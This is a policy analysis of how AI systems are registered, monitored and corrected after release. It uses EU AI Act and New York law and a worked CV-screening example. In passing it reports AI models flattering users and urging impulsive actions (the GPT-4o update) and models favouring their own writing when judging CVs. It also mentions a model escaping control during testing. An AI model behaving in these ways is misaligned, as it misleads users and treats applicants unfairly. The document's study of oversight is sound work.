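# Monitoring AI systems after release: who registers them, who watches them and who raises the alarm

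## The tasks and the parties

Post-release monitoring of AI systems means watching a system while people use it, to check whether it still meets the rules it met at release. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have long done something similar, called post-market surveillance. A clinical trial tests a drug on a fairly small group of selected patients, and some side effects appear only when many more people, often with other illnesses, take it. AI systems present the same difficulty, and they can also change after they are sold. A provider can replace the model behind an online service overnight and keep the name.

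Five roles matter, and one organisation can hold several of them. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and releases it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. An assessor examines a system against the rules and issues a finding or certificate. A monitor watches the system in use after release. An authority is the public body with legal power to demand information, order changes, withdraw a system or impose a fine. The words "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU's AI Act. The Act's definitions, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe post-market monitoring as something providers do and include no outside monitor.

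In an invented example, a provider sells a CV-screening system to fifty employers. The system reads job applications and rejects the weaker ones before a recruiter sees them. An assessor has certified that it wrongly rejects a qualified applicant in at most 1% of reviewed cases. These are all the applications, accepted or rejected, that a trained recruiter also reads without knowing the system's decision. After the sale, the provider updates the system every month.

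### Why compliance can lapse

The certificate describes one version of the system, tested on the applications the assessor had available. An update is the most obvious way it can go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. In wide use, it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for this behaviour, and it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

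Outsiders often cannot tell that an update has happened. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they repeated the test two months later through the same access point, the behaviour had completely reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that an access point is only a name, which the provider can keep while replacing the version behind it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had already found, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

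A system can also become less accurate without being altered, because the people it deals with change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that researchers had trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. When the unaltered model was applied to patients from 2017–2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than before in a group of 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis. That decline was modest for most of a decade, but accuracy can fall further when a system is used at a new site. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a check by outside researchers of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. At one large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all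 hospital stays.

Performance does not always decline, though. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's blood-culture tool for a year from October 2021. The tool's performance held steady even though Covid protocols were changing by the month and its training data contained no Covid patients. This counts against the simplest remedy, a certificate that expires after a fixed period. A yearly expiry date would have made that hospital pay for an unnecessary assessment, and it could have left the GPT-4o fault in place for months.

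An automated hiring screen can also become less reliable without any change to its code. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes a cover letter to fit the advertisement. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. They measured the choices of human employers, but an automated screen that had learned from earlier hiring to favour tailored letters would now be relying on a much weaker signal. The choice of writing tool may matter too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models judge CVs and found that most favoured their own writing over a human's, even when the quality of the content was equal. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the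 screener were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who submitted human-written CVs. The fifty employers' rate of wrong rejections could therefore change because applicants had switched to a different chatbot.

New uses are harder to spot because they can arise without any change in the software or the quality of its answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. In the invented case, the assessor tested the screen on applications for office jobs. An employer might then use it on nurses, or on its own staff when they seek promotion, and the 1% figure would not apply to either group.

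Several of these causes can occur together and involve different parties. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the illustrative example of a hospital that uses an AI triage system during an outbreak among older patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many of the clinicians disagree and want a full re-assessment. Under EU law, the dispute would depend on whether there has been a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Somebody has to know about both sets of changes to decide this.

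An assessor can also miss faults that are already present but rare. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that if one query in a million produces a harmful answer and the system handles a million queries a day, the harm occurs about once a day on average. A test of 1,000 queries would miss it 999 times in 1,000. They also put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

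An average can hide a fault in a similar way. Suppose applicants with a particular disability make up 0.5% of the reviewed cases. The screening system could reject every qualified applicant in this group and still stay under its 1% limit if it made few other mistakes. All fifty employers would then repeat the same error, so a person rejected by one would probably be rejected by the rest. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) raises the possibility that discrimination risks could become correlated when many companies rely heavily on a few CV-screening systems.

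### The tasks in order

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) sorts the regulator's tools into registration, monitoring and enforcement, and compares them with the licences, inspections and enforcement actions of the US Food and Drug Administration. Dividing the work more finely into seven tasks (assess, register, enrol, observe, raise an alarm, verify, act) makes it easier to see where one body hands over to another.

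The assessor first issues the certificate and records the baseline, which consists of the system's version, permitted use and measured behaviour. A monitor compares later behaviour against this baseline. For the CV screen, the baseline might be version 1, permitted for the first round of selection for office jobs, with wrong rejections in 0.7% of reviewed cases. The provider then registers the system and its own name in an official record, so that the authority knows which systems exist and whom to call.

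Enrolment assigns a registered system to a named monitor. Without it, a system can sit in a public database for years without anyone examining how it behaves. The step is easy to overlook because a register looks like supervision. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the EU sequence as assessment, registration, a signed declaration and sale, followed by surveillance by authorities and reports from deployers. The sequence has no separate enrolment step. In the invented case, enrolment gives the monitor a copy of the baseline and a right to the reviewed cases of all fifty employers.

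Suppose each employer reviews 40 applications a month, for a total of 2,000. A system exactly at its 1% limit would wrongly reject about 20 of them. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, there would be about 40 wrong rejections, and a monitor with the pooled figures would have good reason to look closer. A single employer would not, because even at the doubled rate it should expect only 0.8 wrong rejections in its 40 cases and has a 45% chance of finding none.

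Suppose that the reviewers find 40 wrong rejections in the month of the fourth update, which brings in version 5. The monitor raises an alarm, which is a notice that the evidence of a breach has crossed a threshold fixed in advance. Somebody then has to verify which version each employer was running and whether the assessor examined that version. They find that 38 employers had installed version 5 and 12 were still on version 4. The first group had 36 wrong rejections in 1,520 cases (2.4%) and the second had 4 in 480 (0.8%), which points to the update as the cause. If the two rates had been similar, a change in the applicants would have been the better guess. A monitor can also check versions every month without waiting for an alarm, and would then learn sooner that employers were no longer running the certified version.

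The last task is to act. The provider can restore version 4, the employers can reconsider the people they turned away, and the authority can order both if they don't do so voluntarily. But time is short. The reviewers needed the whole month to collect their cases. If the alarm and the verification take another month, version 6 is already in use and version 7 is about to replace it. An order that names version 5 then applies to software that no employer still runs, and someone has to observe the newer versions to find out whether they have the same fault.

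### When one body holds several tasks

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI assessed the model, monitored it and acted on the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable trial and went ahead, a decision it later said was wrong. Having all three tasks helped OpenAI respond quickly after the release. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, a partial fix went out that night and the full rollback began on Monday. An outside monitor would have struggled to match that, since the provider sees the early usage first and has the previous version ready. But the response depended on the provider's own judgement. If OpenAI had decided that the flattery was tolerable, an outsider would have had little except anecdotes to challenge that decision. More paperwork would not necessarily have helped.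 *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that adding documentation to a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification.

An assessor that also monitors the system after release knows the baseline better than anyone. But each alarm it raises gives people reason to ask whether its original certificate was sound, and if the provider pays for both services, the assessor may also lose a client.

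Deployers see what happens to real applicants. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) notes that the provider of a high-risk system (one with a sensitive use listed in the law) often does not operate it and so needs deployers' cooperation to monitor it. Collecting records from fifty employers takes time. An employer that reports its wrong rejections may also be giving the people it rejected evidence against it, so it has a reason to review few cases or to review them leniently.

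When the authority also does the monitoring, it can issue an order without waiting for another body to hand over evidence. But the same officials then gather and judge the evidence, and if they also approved the system, they are judging their own approval. An authority short of technical staff may also be slow to notice problems. Giving each task to a different body removes most of these conflicts, but it adds a delay at each handover and can leave a monitor without the power to act on what it finds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US standards institute NIST, includes "If anything is found, who can act on it?" among the questions participants asked at its workshops.

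The choice of who observes and raises the alarm shapes the rest. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that governments in other fields either monitor directly, as the US road-safety agency does with vehicles, or require private bodies to monitor and report. This gives three basic arrangements, in which the monitor is the government, the provider or a private body independent of the provider. In all three, the authority keeps its legal power to order changes.

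| Arrangement | Who observes and raises the alarm | Where the fifty employers send their reviewed cases | Who receives the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider watches itself | The provider | To the provider | The authority |
| An independent monitor watches | A private body separate from the provider | To the independent monitor | The provider and the authority |
| A public body watches | The authority, or another public body | To the public body | The provider, and the authority if it is a separate body |

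## Who registers a system, and with whom

Before these bodies can monitor a system, they need to learn through registration that it exists and through enrolment that they are responsible for monitoring it. For the CV screen, the register entry might give the provider's name, the product and its permitted use. The enrolment record would add the monitor's name, the date monitoring starts and the monitor's right to be told about new versions.

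A hospital could hire a firm to monitor its sepsis model without any authority knowing about the model. A system could also be registered but have no outside monitor, because the EU and New York have both legislated for registers without assigning a monitor to the systems listed. The provider, the authority, the assessor or the deployer could assign one.

### The provider registers and enrols its own system

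On this route the provider files the entry, picks a monitor, sends it the baseline and tells customers where to send their reviewed cases. EU and New York law require some form of filing. Under their registration rules, enrolling with an outside monitor is possible but not required. The closest equivalent to such a monitor in US state laws and bills is the independent verification organization (IVO), a non-government assessor that the state designates or licenses.

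Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its high-risk system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into use (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This covers the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, except for critical infrastructure systems, which providers register nationally. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

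A provider must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that the provider decides poses too little risk to count as high-risk. The Commission originally wanted to drop this requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the member states where the system is available. They must still write the reasons down before the system goes on sale, and an authority can ask for them.

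The shorter form makes a wrong decision harder to spot. If the provider of the CV screen claimed that it merely sorts documents, an official would see only the claimed exception and a description of the system's purpose. The official would have to find these suspicious enough to ask for the rest.

It is unclear when the duty to register starts. The database article originally applied from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 71*). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the main rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. But it postponed only sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and registration is in section 5, according to the contents list in the European Commission's *Article 71*. Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed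 back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would set up the database only in the second half of 2027, and that the article, which was not postponed, could still imply a duty to register by 2 August 2026.

A decent argument against that reading is that the Omnibus did postpone Section 1, which contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty arguably applies to no systems until December 2027. Providers also need a working database to file in, and the European Commission has so far put up only a proof-of-concept site, the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

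Older systems may never appear in the database. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A CV-screening tool sold to private employers in 2026 could therefore stay out of the database as long as its provider made only minor updates.

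New York's RAISE Act requires companies, not individual systems, to register. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the general-purpose models requiring the most computing power. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating one of these models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts for officials, but does not list any models.

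The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Releasing a new model does not require a new filing, because it changes none of that information. Officials learn of the release from a separate report that the Act requires the developer to publish. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. Other penalties can be added. Publicity may work better than the fine, because the state will publish the list of companies that have filed, and so few companies train models of this size that a missing name should be easy to notice.

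If providers registered their own systems, a provider could leave one out by not filing or by classifying it as outside the rules. It would also choose its own monitor and would prefer a lenient one. The monitor would learn of a new version only if the provider announced it, and an unregistered system would go undetected until a customer, competitor or official noticed it.

### The authority assigns a monitor

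The authority could instead make enrolment with a monitor part of registration. After the provider files its entry, the authority would register the system and name a monitor in the same decision, and sales could not begin until the monitor confirmed that it had the baseline. A provider could then avoid monitoring only by not registering. As a condition of registration, the authority could also require the provider to notify it and the monitor of each new version at the same time.

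No law or proposal described here contains this whole route, but the AI Act has parts of it. Providers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's criterion for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its provider has not notified it, and a panel of scientific experts can prompt the Commission to examine such a model. Designation comes close to enrolment, because the Commission itself supervises these models.

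In an emergency, the authority may also be the first to know about a system. It can allow a high-risk system into use before the assessment is complete, for example to protect lives, and must then inform the Commission and the other member states. Police and civil protection services may start using a system first and request permission afterwards. A monitor would be especially useful then, because nobody has finished testing the system, but the Act does not require the authority to appoint one.

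*AI Model Registries* proposes a national, government-run register for the most capable models. Its sample thresholds include training with at least 10^26 calculations, so an ordinary CV-screening system would not qualify. At first, governments would rely on reports from developers instead of monitoring the registered models directly. Developers would report which safety indicators they track, what values trigger a response, what the response is and when they would tell the government. The proposal argues that direct government monitoring would be hard without robust national standards. The approach is also meant to keep the burden on developers low.

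That is reasonable advice for a government with few technical staff, but it leaves officials relying on the developer's description of its own monitoring. For the CV screen, they would learn that the provider reviews wrong rejections every month and acts when they reach, say, 3%, but not how many there had been. The advice covers only monitoring by the government, so a government could follow it and still assign each model to an independent monitor.

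Under the proposal, developers would also group similar models into a family and file a full entry only when a new version exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20% in size, training computation or training data, or on certain dangerous capabilities. For smaller changes they would report only the new version's name, and they would check all their entries twice a year. OpenAI would probably have reported only a new name for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people, but a monitor would still have known from that when to start looking.

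### The assessor hands the system over

An assessor could send its baseline measurements of a system's behaviour directly to a monitor on the day it issues the certificate. The provider would then have no chance to present the results more favourably. This too is only a theoretical option at present.

EU law has a more limited version. A notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state's authority, must tell that authority about every certificate it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a rejection from a second assessor. Neither the authority nor the other notified bodies are responsible for watching the system in use.

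The larger difficulty is that many systems never undergo outside assessment. EU law lets providers of most listed systems, including those for hiring, assess their own compliance. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these systems later, but among the listed uses, the Omnibus's categories for designating notified bodies cover only biometric systems such as face recognition. The CV screen's certificate would therefore be voluntary in the EU. If only assessors could enrol systems, a provider could avoid monitoring by not seeking a certificate.

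The law would also have to settle who chooses the monitor. If the assessor chose, it could pick itself or a business partner that was unlikely to embarrass it. An assessor learns of a new version only when the provider considers the change large enough to need a fresh assessment. In the EU, the assessor may hear nothing for years, because a certificate for a listed system can last four years. Assessors cannot easily find unregistered systems, but an authority can use their refusals to check whether a rejected product has gone on sale anyway.

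### The deployer registers its use

Deployers know where a system runs and what they use it for. The AI Act therefore requires public authorities to register before they use most listed high-risk systems. They select the provider's entry in the database and add their own use. Private deployers may do the same voluntarily, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. New York City set up an earlier register of this kind under a mayoral order in 2019. City agencies recorded the algorithmic tools they used, each tool's purpose and the date it came into use.

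A deployer has to select an existing entry, so it notices at once if there isn't one. *AI Model Registries* proposes making checks by deployers the main means of enforcement. Businesses that use a model large enough to require registration would have to check that it was registered, and would face fines if they did not. A public search page and a unique identifier for each model would make the check quick. The paper compares this to the US system in which employers verify that a new worker may legally work in the country.

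Such checks work best for products with many customers. If each of the fifty employers independently has a 10% chance of looking up the CV screen, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. For a system with a single customer, it would be 10%.

Voluntary registration gives a monitor much less data. If three of the fifty employers are public bodies, the database might show only those three. Together they have 120 reviewed cases a month, which would contain on average 1.2 wrong rejections at the 1% limit and 2.4 if the rate doubled. Chance could easily produce that difference. A monitor needs data from the private employers too, so the duty to register would have to cover them.

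Deployers also should not each choose their own monitor. If fifty employers used fifty different monitors, each monitor would again have only 40 cases, too few to reveal the pattern. A better arrangement would attach one monitor to the provider's entry, so that every employer that selected the system would share it. Of these steps, EU law requires only registration by public authorities. A deployer may still not know which version it is running, since the provider can replace an online system without telling it. But the deployer is the first to know when it starts using a system meant for screening office applicants to screen nurses, and a duty to update its entry would require it to report that change.

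### What the entry should contain

The monitor needs six pieces of information about each system. The last column of the table is a suggestion about what the public should see.

| Field | Entry for the CV screen | Who supplies it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One code, used by all fifty employers | The authority | Yes |
| Version | Version 5, with its release date | The provider, at each update | Yes |
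| Permitted use | First round of selection for office jobs | The provider, confirmed by the assessor | Yes |
| Baseline | Version 1: wrong rejections in 0.7% of reviewed cases | The assessor | The rate, but not the test cases |
| Deployers | The fifty employers and the version each one runs | The deployers | Public bodies only |
| Contact for alarms | A named person at the provider and at each employer | The provider and the deployers | No |

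The EU database will cover about half of this. The form in the Act's Annex VIII requires the system's trade name, a reference that makes it traceable, its intended purpose, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. It has no separate field for the version or for an outside monitor. The closest thing it has to a baseline is the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. *AI Model Registries* describes the EU database as primarily a contact directory.

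A public baseline rate lets employers compare products, but a provider could tune its system to pass the test cases if they were public. It is less clear whether to publish the names of private employers, because applicants have an interest in knowing which software rejected them, while a provider may regard its customer list as a trade secret. The monitor and the authority need the full list whether or not it is published. New York omits contact details from its published list of developers, so the people named avoid a large number of messages and the public loses little.

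The EU makes most of its database public, free and machine-readable, whereas *AI Model Registries* proposes showing the public only whether a given model is registered. The difference makes sense given what each register would hold. An attacker could make considerable use of test results showing how far a frontier model can help with a biological weapon, but little use of a hiring tool's error rate.

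If the fifty employers are in several countries with separate national registers, an alarm in one country may not reach an authority in another that has registered the same product under a different name. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, propose a federated system in which each jurisdiction keeps its own register but all use the same identifiers. A new international foundation would maintain the identifiers and a common data format. The proposal is modelled on the Legal Entity Identifier for companies in financial markets, where a global body sets the rules and local organisations issue the codes.

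Each jurisdiction would have an "AI Office" to decide what providers must submit and what the public can see. The proposal gives three invented registers of hiring systems as examples. In one, standard measurements suggest that one system discriminates directly by race and that another does so through applicants' postcodes. An office that saw such results could order a closer examination. Some measurements would be automatic. The office's server would send the system test cases that the provider has not seen, and the system would return its decisions.

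An office could cheaply repeat this test after every update to get a fresh baseline. It would still have to check that the provider had connected the same system that customers use. The register would also need to record the version beside each result. Otherwise, an office abroad might rely on version 1's score while employers there were running version 5. Buckley and colleagues let each jurisdiction choose which measurements to require. That makes agreement easier, but a country that required none would have only an identifier to share.

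### Systems used only inside the company

Most of these ways of finding an unregistered system depend on customers, but a company can use a system for months before selling it, or never sell it. Kwon and Casper (2026) examine this in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, for AI companies that use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. These internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's software or start training runs. They have no outside customers to look them up in a register, and there are no public complaints about them.

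A rule that starts with release to the market misses systems used only inside the company that built them. The EU's AI Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use. Once the rules apply, a provider that screened its own job applicants with its CV system would have to register it, even before the first sale. The Act is less clear about general-purpose models, because it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that a model would usually be covered once the company had built it into a system for internal use, but this reading is untested. They also note that the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

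New York's registration duty applies to developing and operating a model as well as releasing one, so a company that sold nothing would still have to file. Officials would know whom to ask, but the statement would not list the company's internal systems. A separate provision requires large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. California requires the same summaries but has no register. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

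The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows why a register matters. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a system covered by the law, and if the system was used only inside the company, they might need the same material to find out. The bill's ban on releasing a system without complying would not help, because it would apply only when the system left the company.

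Registration could begin before public release. Drug companies in the US register new drugs before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacture. *AI Model Registries* considered a similar approach but chose public release as the trigger, mainly because early information is less reliable and developers build many models they never release. It accepted that a model could cause harm before release if it leaked or escaped control during testing.

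A compromise would be to require registration when a company starts to rely on a system for real work. Kwon and Casper point out that this can happen gradually, and that a poorly chosen threshold could burden ordinary research. The trigger would therefore have to be an event the company can date, such as a system getting permission to change live software or beginning to make decisions about staff. One entry could cover several internal copies of a model if it listed each copy and its permissions.

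The authority would still have trouble finding a company that ignored the rule. It would mostly have to rely on an incident report, the eventual release of the system or an employee who spoke up. California protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report those risks, and requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's Act.

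## Monitoring by the provider under public supervision

Once an authority knows that a system exists, it can leave the monitoring to the provider, the company that built it. The provider collects the evidence, decides whether the system still meets the rules and corrects it if it does not. The authority supervises the provider and can ask for records, inspect the company and step in when it thinks the provider has judged badly. The EU's AI Act sets out this arrangement in detail for high-risk systems.

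### The provider's plan

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks. The aim is to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For as long as the system is in use, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on its performance from deployers or other sources. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. For the CV screen, that might include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

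The provider describes its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. As a result, two providers of CV-screening systems may measure different things, which would make it harder for an official to tell which product is worse.

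A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), shows what such a plan could contain. The provider chooses indicators from its risk assessment, and software records them and sends an alert when one leaves its normal range. Staff also test the system's accuracy at intervals and keep the results. A system that must score at least 98% passes every test if it scores 99.8%, 99.6% and then 99.2%, but the stored results show a decline. The guide recommends an independent assessment only "if possible".

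One of the guide's two running examples is a system that recommends employees for promotion. As with the CV screen, nobody can tell from the system's output whether it was right to turn someone down. AESIA therefore recommends that human resources staff assess a control sample of employees by the old manual procedure, so that the provider can compare the two sets of decisions, as it can with the reviewed cases in the CV example. The control sample also helps when the provider retrains the system, because training only on promotions the system had recommended would strengthen the original bias each time.

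### The employers' part

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the CV screen runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the logs instead and has a similar duty to keep them. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

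*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the monitoring part of this duty as passive observation, even though deployers are the closest to what the system does. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the criticism also applies to the CV screen. A log can show that the system rejected an applicant, but only the recruiter's blind review can show that she was qualified, and Article 26 does not itself require such a review. The provider could ask for one in its instructions, which deployers must follow, but the paper argues that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

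### Who checks the provider

The provider of a hiring system carries out a self-assessment before release. It checks its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It then examines the technical documentation and confirms that its development process and monitoring match what the documents describe. No outsider has to read the monitoring plan at this stage.

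Some other systems do go to a notified body. A provider of biometric systems must use one if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, and may choose to even if it has. The notified body then audits the provider periodically to make sure it maintains and applies its quality management system. The notified body gives the provider a report and may retest the AI system. The Act sets no interval for these audits. The Omnibus extended the audit rules to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

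These audits mainly examine the company. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* distinguishes audits of organisations from audits of technical systems and argues that each needs the other. A notified body auditing the CV provider might find that staff had reviewed the figures every month and signed every form, yet not learn that version 5 was rejecting twice as many qualified people.

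For hiring systems, the main outside check is the market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and to the provider's training and testing data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the authority can inspect premises unannounced and take products apart to see how they work. They list three ways authorities learn of problems: information that companies must file, alerts from outsiders such as whistleblowers, and their own investigations. The provider keeps the monthly monitoring data and hands them over on request rather than automatically.

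If the company that makes the CV screen also trained the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities still supervise the fifty employers. A national authority that received worrying reports from employers would have to ask the AI Office to look into the provider. The AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why not, and the CV screen could be updated four more times in that period.

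### One month's data

Suppose one employer reviews its usual 40 applications in the month version 5 arrives and finds two wrong rejections. The table shows how these results reach the authority.

| Step | What should happen | How the data can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs its decisions | The log shows each decision and the version behind it | The log omits the version, or the employer cannot open it |
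| A recruiter reviews 40 applications | She finds two qualified people among those rejected | The employer does no blind review |
| The employer informs the provider | It sends the two errors and the total of 40 | It puts the errors down to chance, or fears claims from applicants |
| The provider combines the reports | It finds 40 wrong rejections in 2,000 cases | Few employers report, or the provider measures something else |
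| The provider judges the result | It concludes that the system has passed its 1% limit | It disputes the reviews or applies a looser limit |
| The provider informs the authority | It reports the fault and restores version 4 | It decides that the fault is not one it has to report |
| The authority examines the evidence | It obtains the logs and the reviewed cases | It has no staff free, or the logs no longer exist |

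Incomplete reporting can mislead the provider as well as leave it uninformed. Suppose that employers report only when they find at least two wrong rejections. If the system's error rate were exactly at the 1% limit, about three of the fifty employers would report in a typical month, and their cases would show an error rate of about 5%. The provider could not rely on that figure without also having reports from the employers that found one error or none, but the words "where relevant" in Article 26 leave room to argue that employers need not send them.

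The provider can also miss errors by choosing the wrong measure. AESIA gives the example of a promotion system with "96% accuracy", meaning that 96 of every 100 employees it recommended deserved promotion. The figure leaves out employees the system wrongly passed over. A CV provider could honestly publish the same kind of figure without counting any of the 40 wrong rejections. Technical standards may not prevent this. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy describes metrics and methods but doesn't set the minimum accuracy a system needs before it can be sold.

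A provider that finds its system in breach must correct it and tell its deployers. It must also tell the authority if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, or has caused a serious incident. Forty wrong rejections would probably meet one of these conditions if the applicants were all disabled, but might not if the errors were spread randomly among applicants. The duty to tell the authority is easy to overlook. In AESIA's promotion example, a company's team discovers that employees of a certain ethnicity or gender are less likely to win promotion, corrects the system and documents the case. The example includes no step for telling the authority, although a breach of EU anti-discrimination law can count as a serious incident.

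Evidence can also be lost through delay. If version 5 ran in April and a national authority referred the matter to the AI Office at the start of June, the reply might not come until October, when employers could begin to delete their April logs. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to preserve data, but it does not supervise these employers, so the national authority would have to secure their logs itself.

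### When the duties begin

The employers' duties under Article 26 start on 2 December 2027, together with the main requirements for AI used in hiring and the other listed uses. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans may therefore appear only three months before providers of hiring systems need it. The exemption for older systems also covers these duties, and the provider of an exempt CV-screening system can keep selling new copies.

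The start date of Article 72, like that of registration, is uncertain because the Omnibus did not postpone it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, treats the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in most regulated products. On this reading, the Omnibus brought the duty forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time.

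This reading follows the wording of the Omnibus, but it would be hard to apply. Under Article 72, providers would have to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The provider of the CV screen would have to monitor it while employers had no matching duty to help. The Omnibus also moved machinery under separate rules and called for equivalent monitoring duties there by 2 August 2028, in line with the date for other high-risk products. This suggests that the legislators expected monitoring to start at the same time as the other requirements.

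### The case for leaving it to the provider

The provider has the best access. It can run the same job applications through versions 4 and 5 and see which decisions changed, without waiting for a recruiter to find the errors. An outsider would need both versions and a legal basis for handling the applicants' data.

Monitoring by the provider can also be much faster than monitoring by a public body. AESIA's other running example is a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute and suddenly makes 3,640. An automatic alert goes to the team responsible, which can examine the pump's records at once. A public body that received a file every month would find out too late to help. OpenAI showed the same advantage when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

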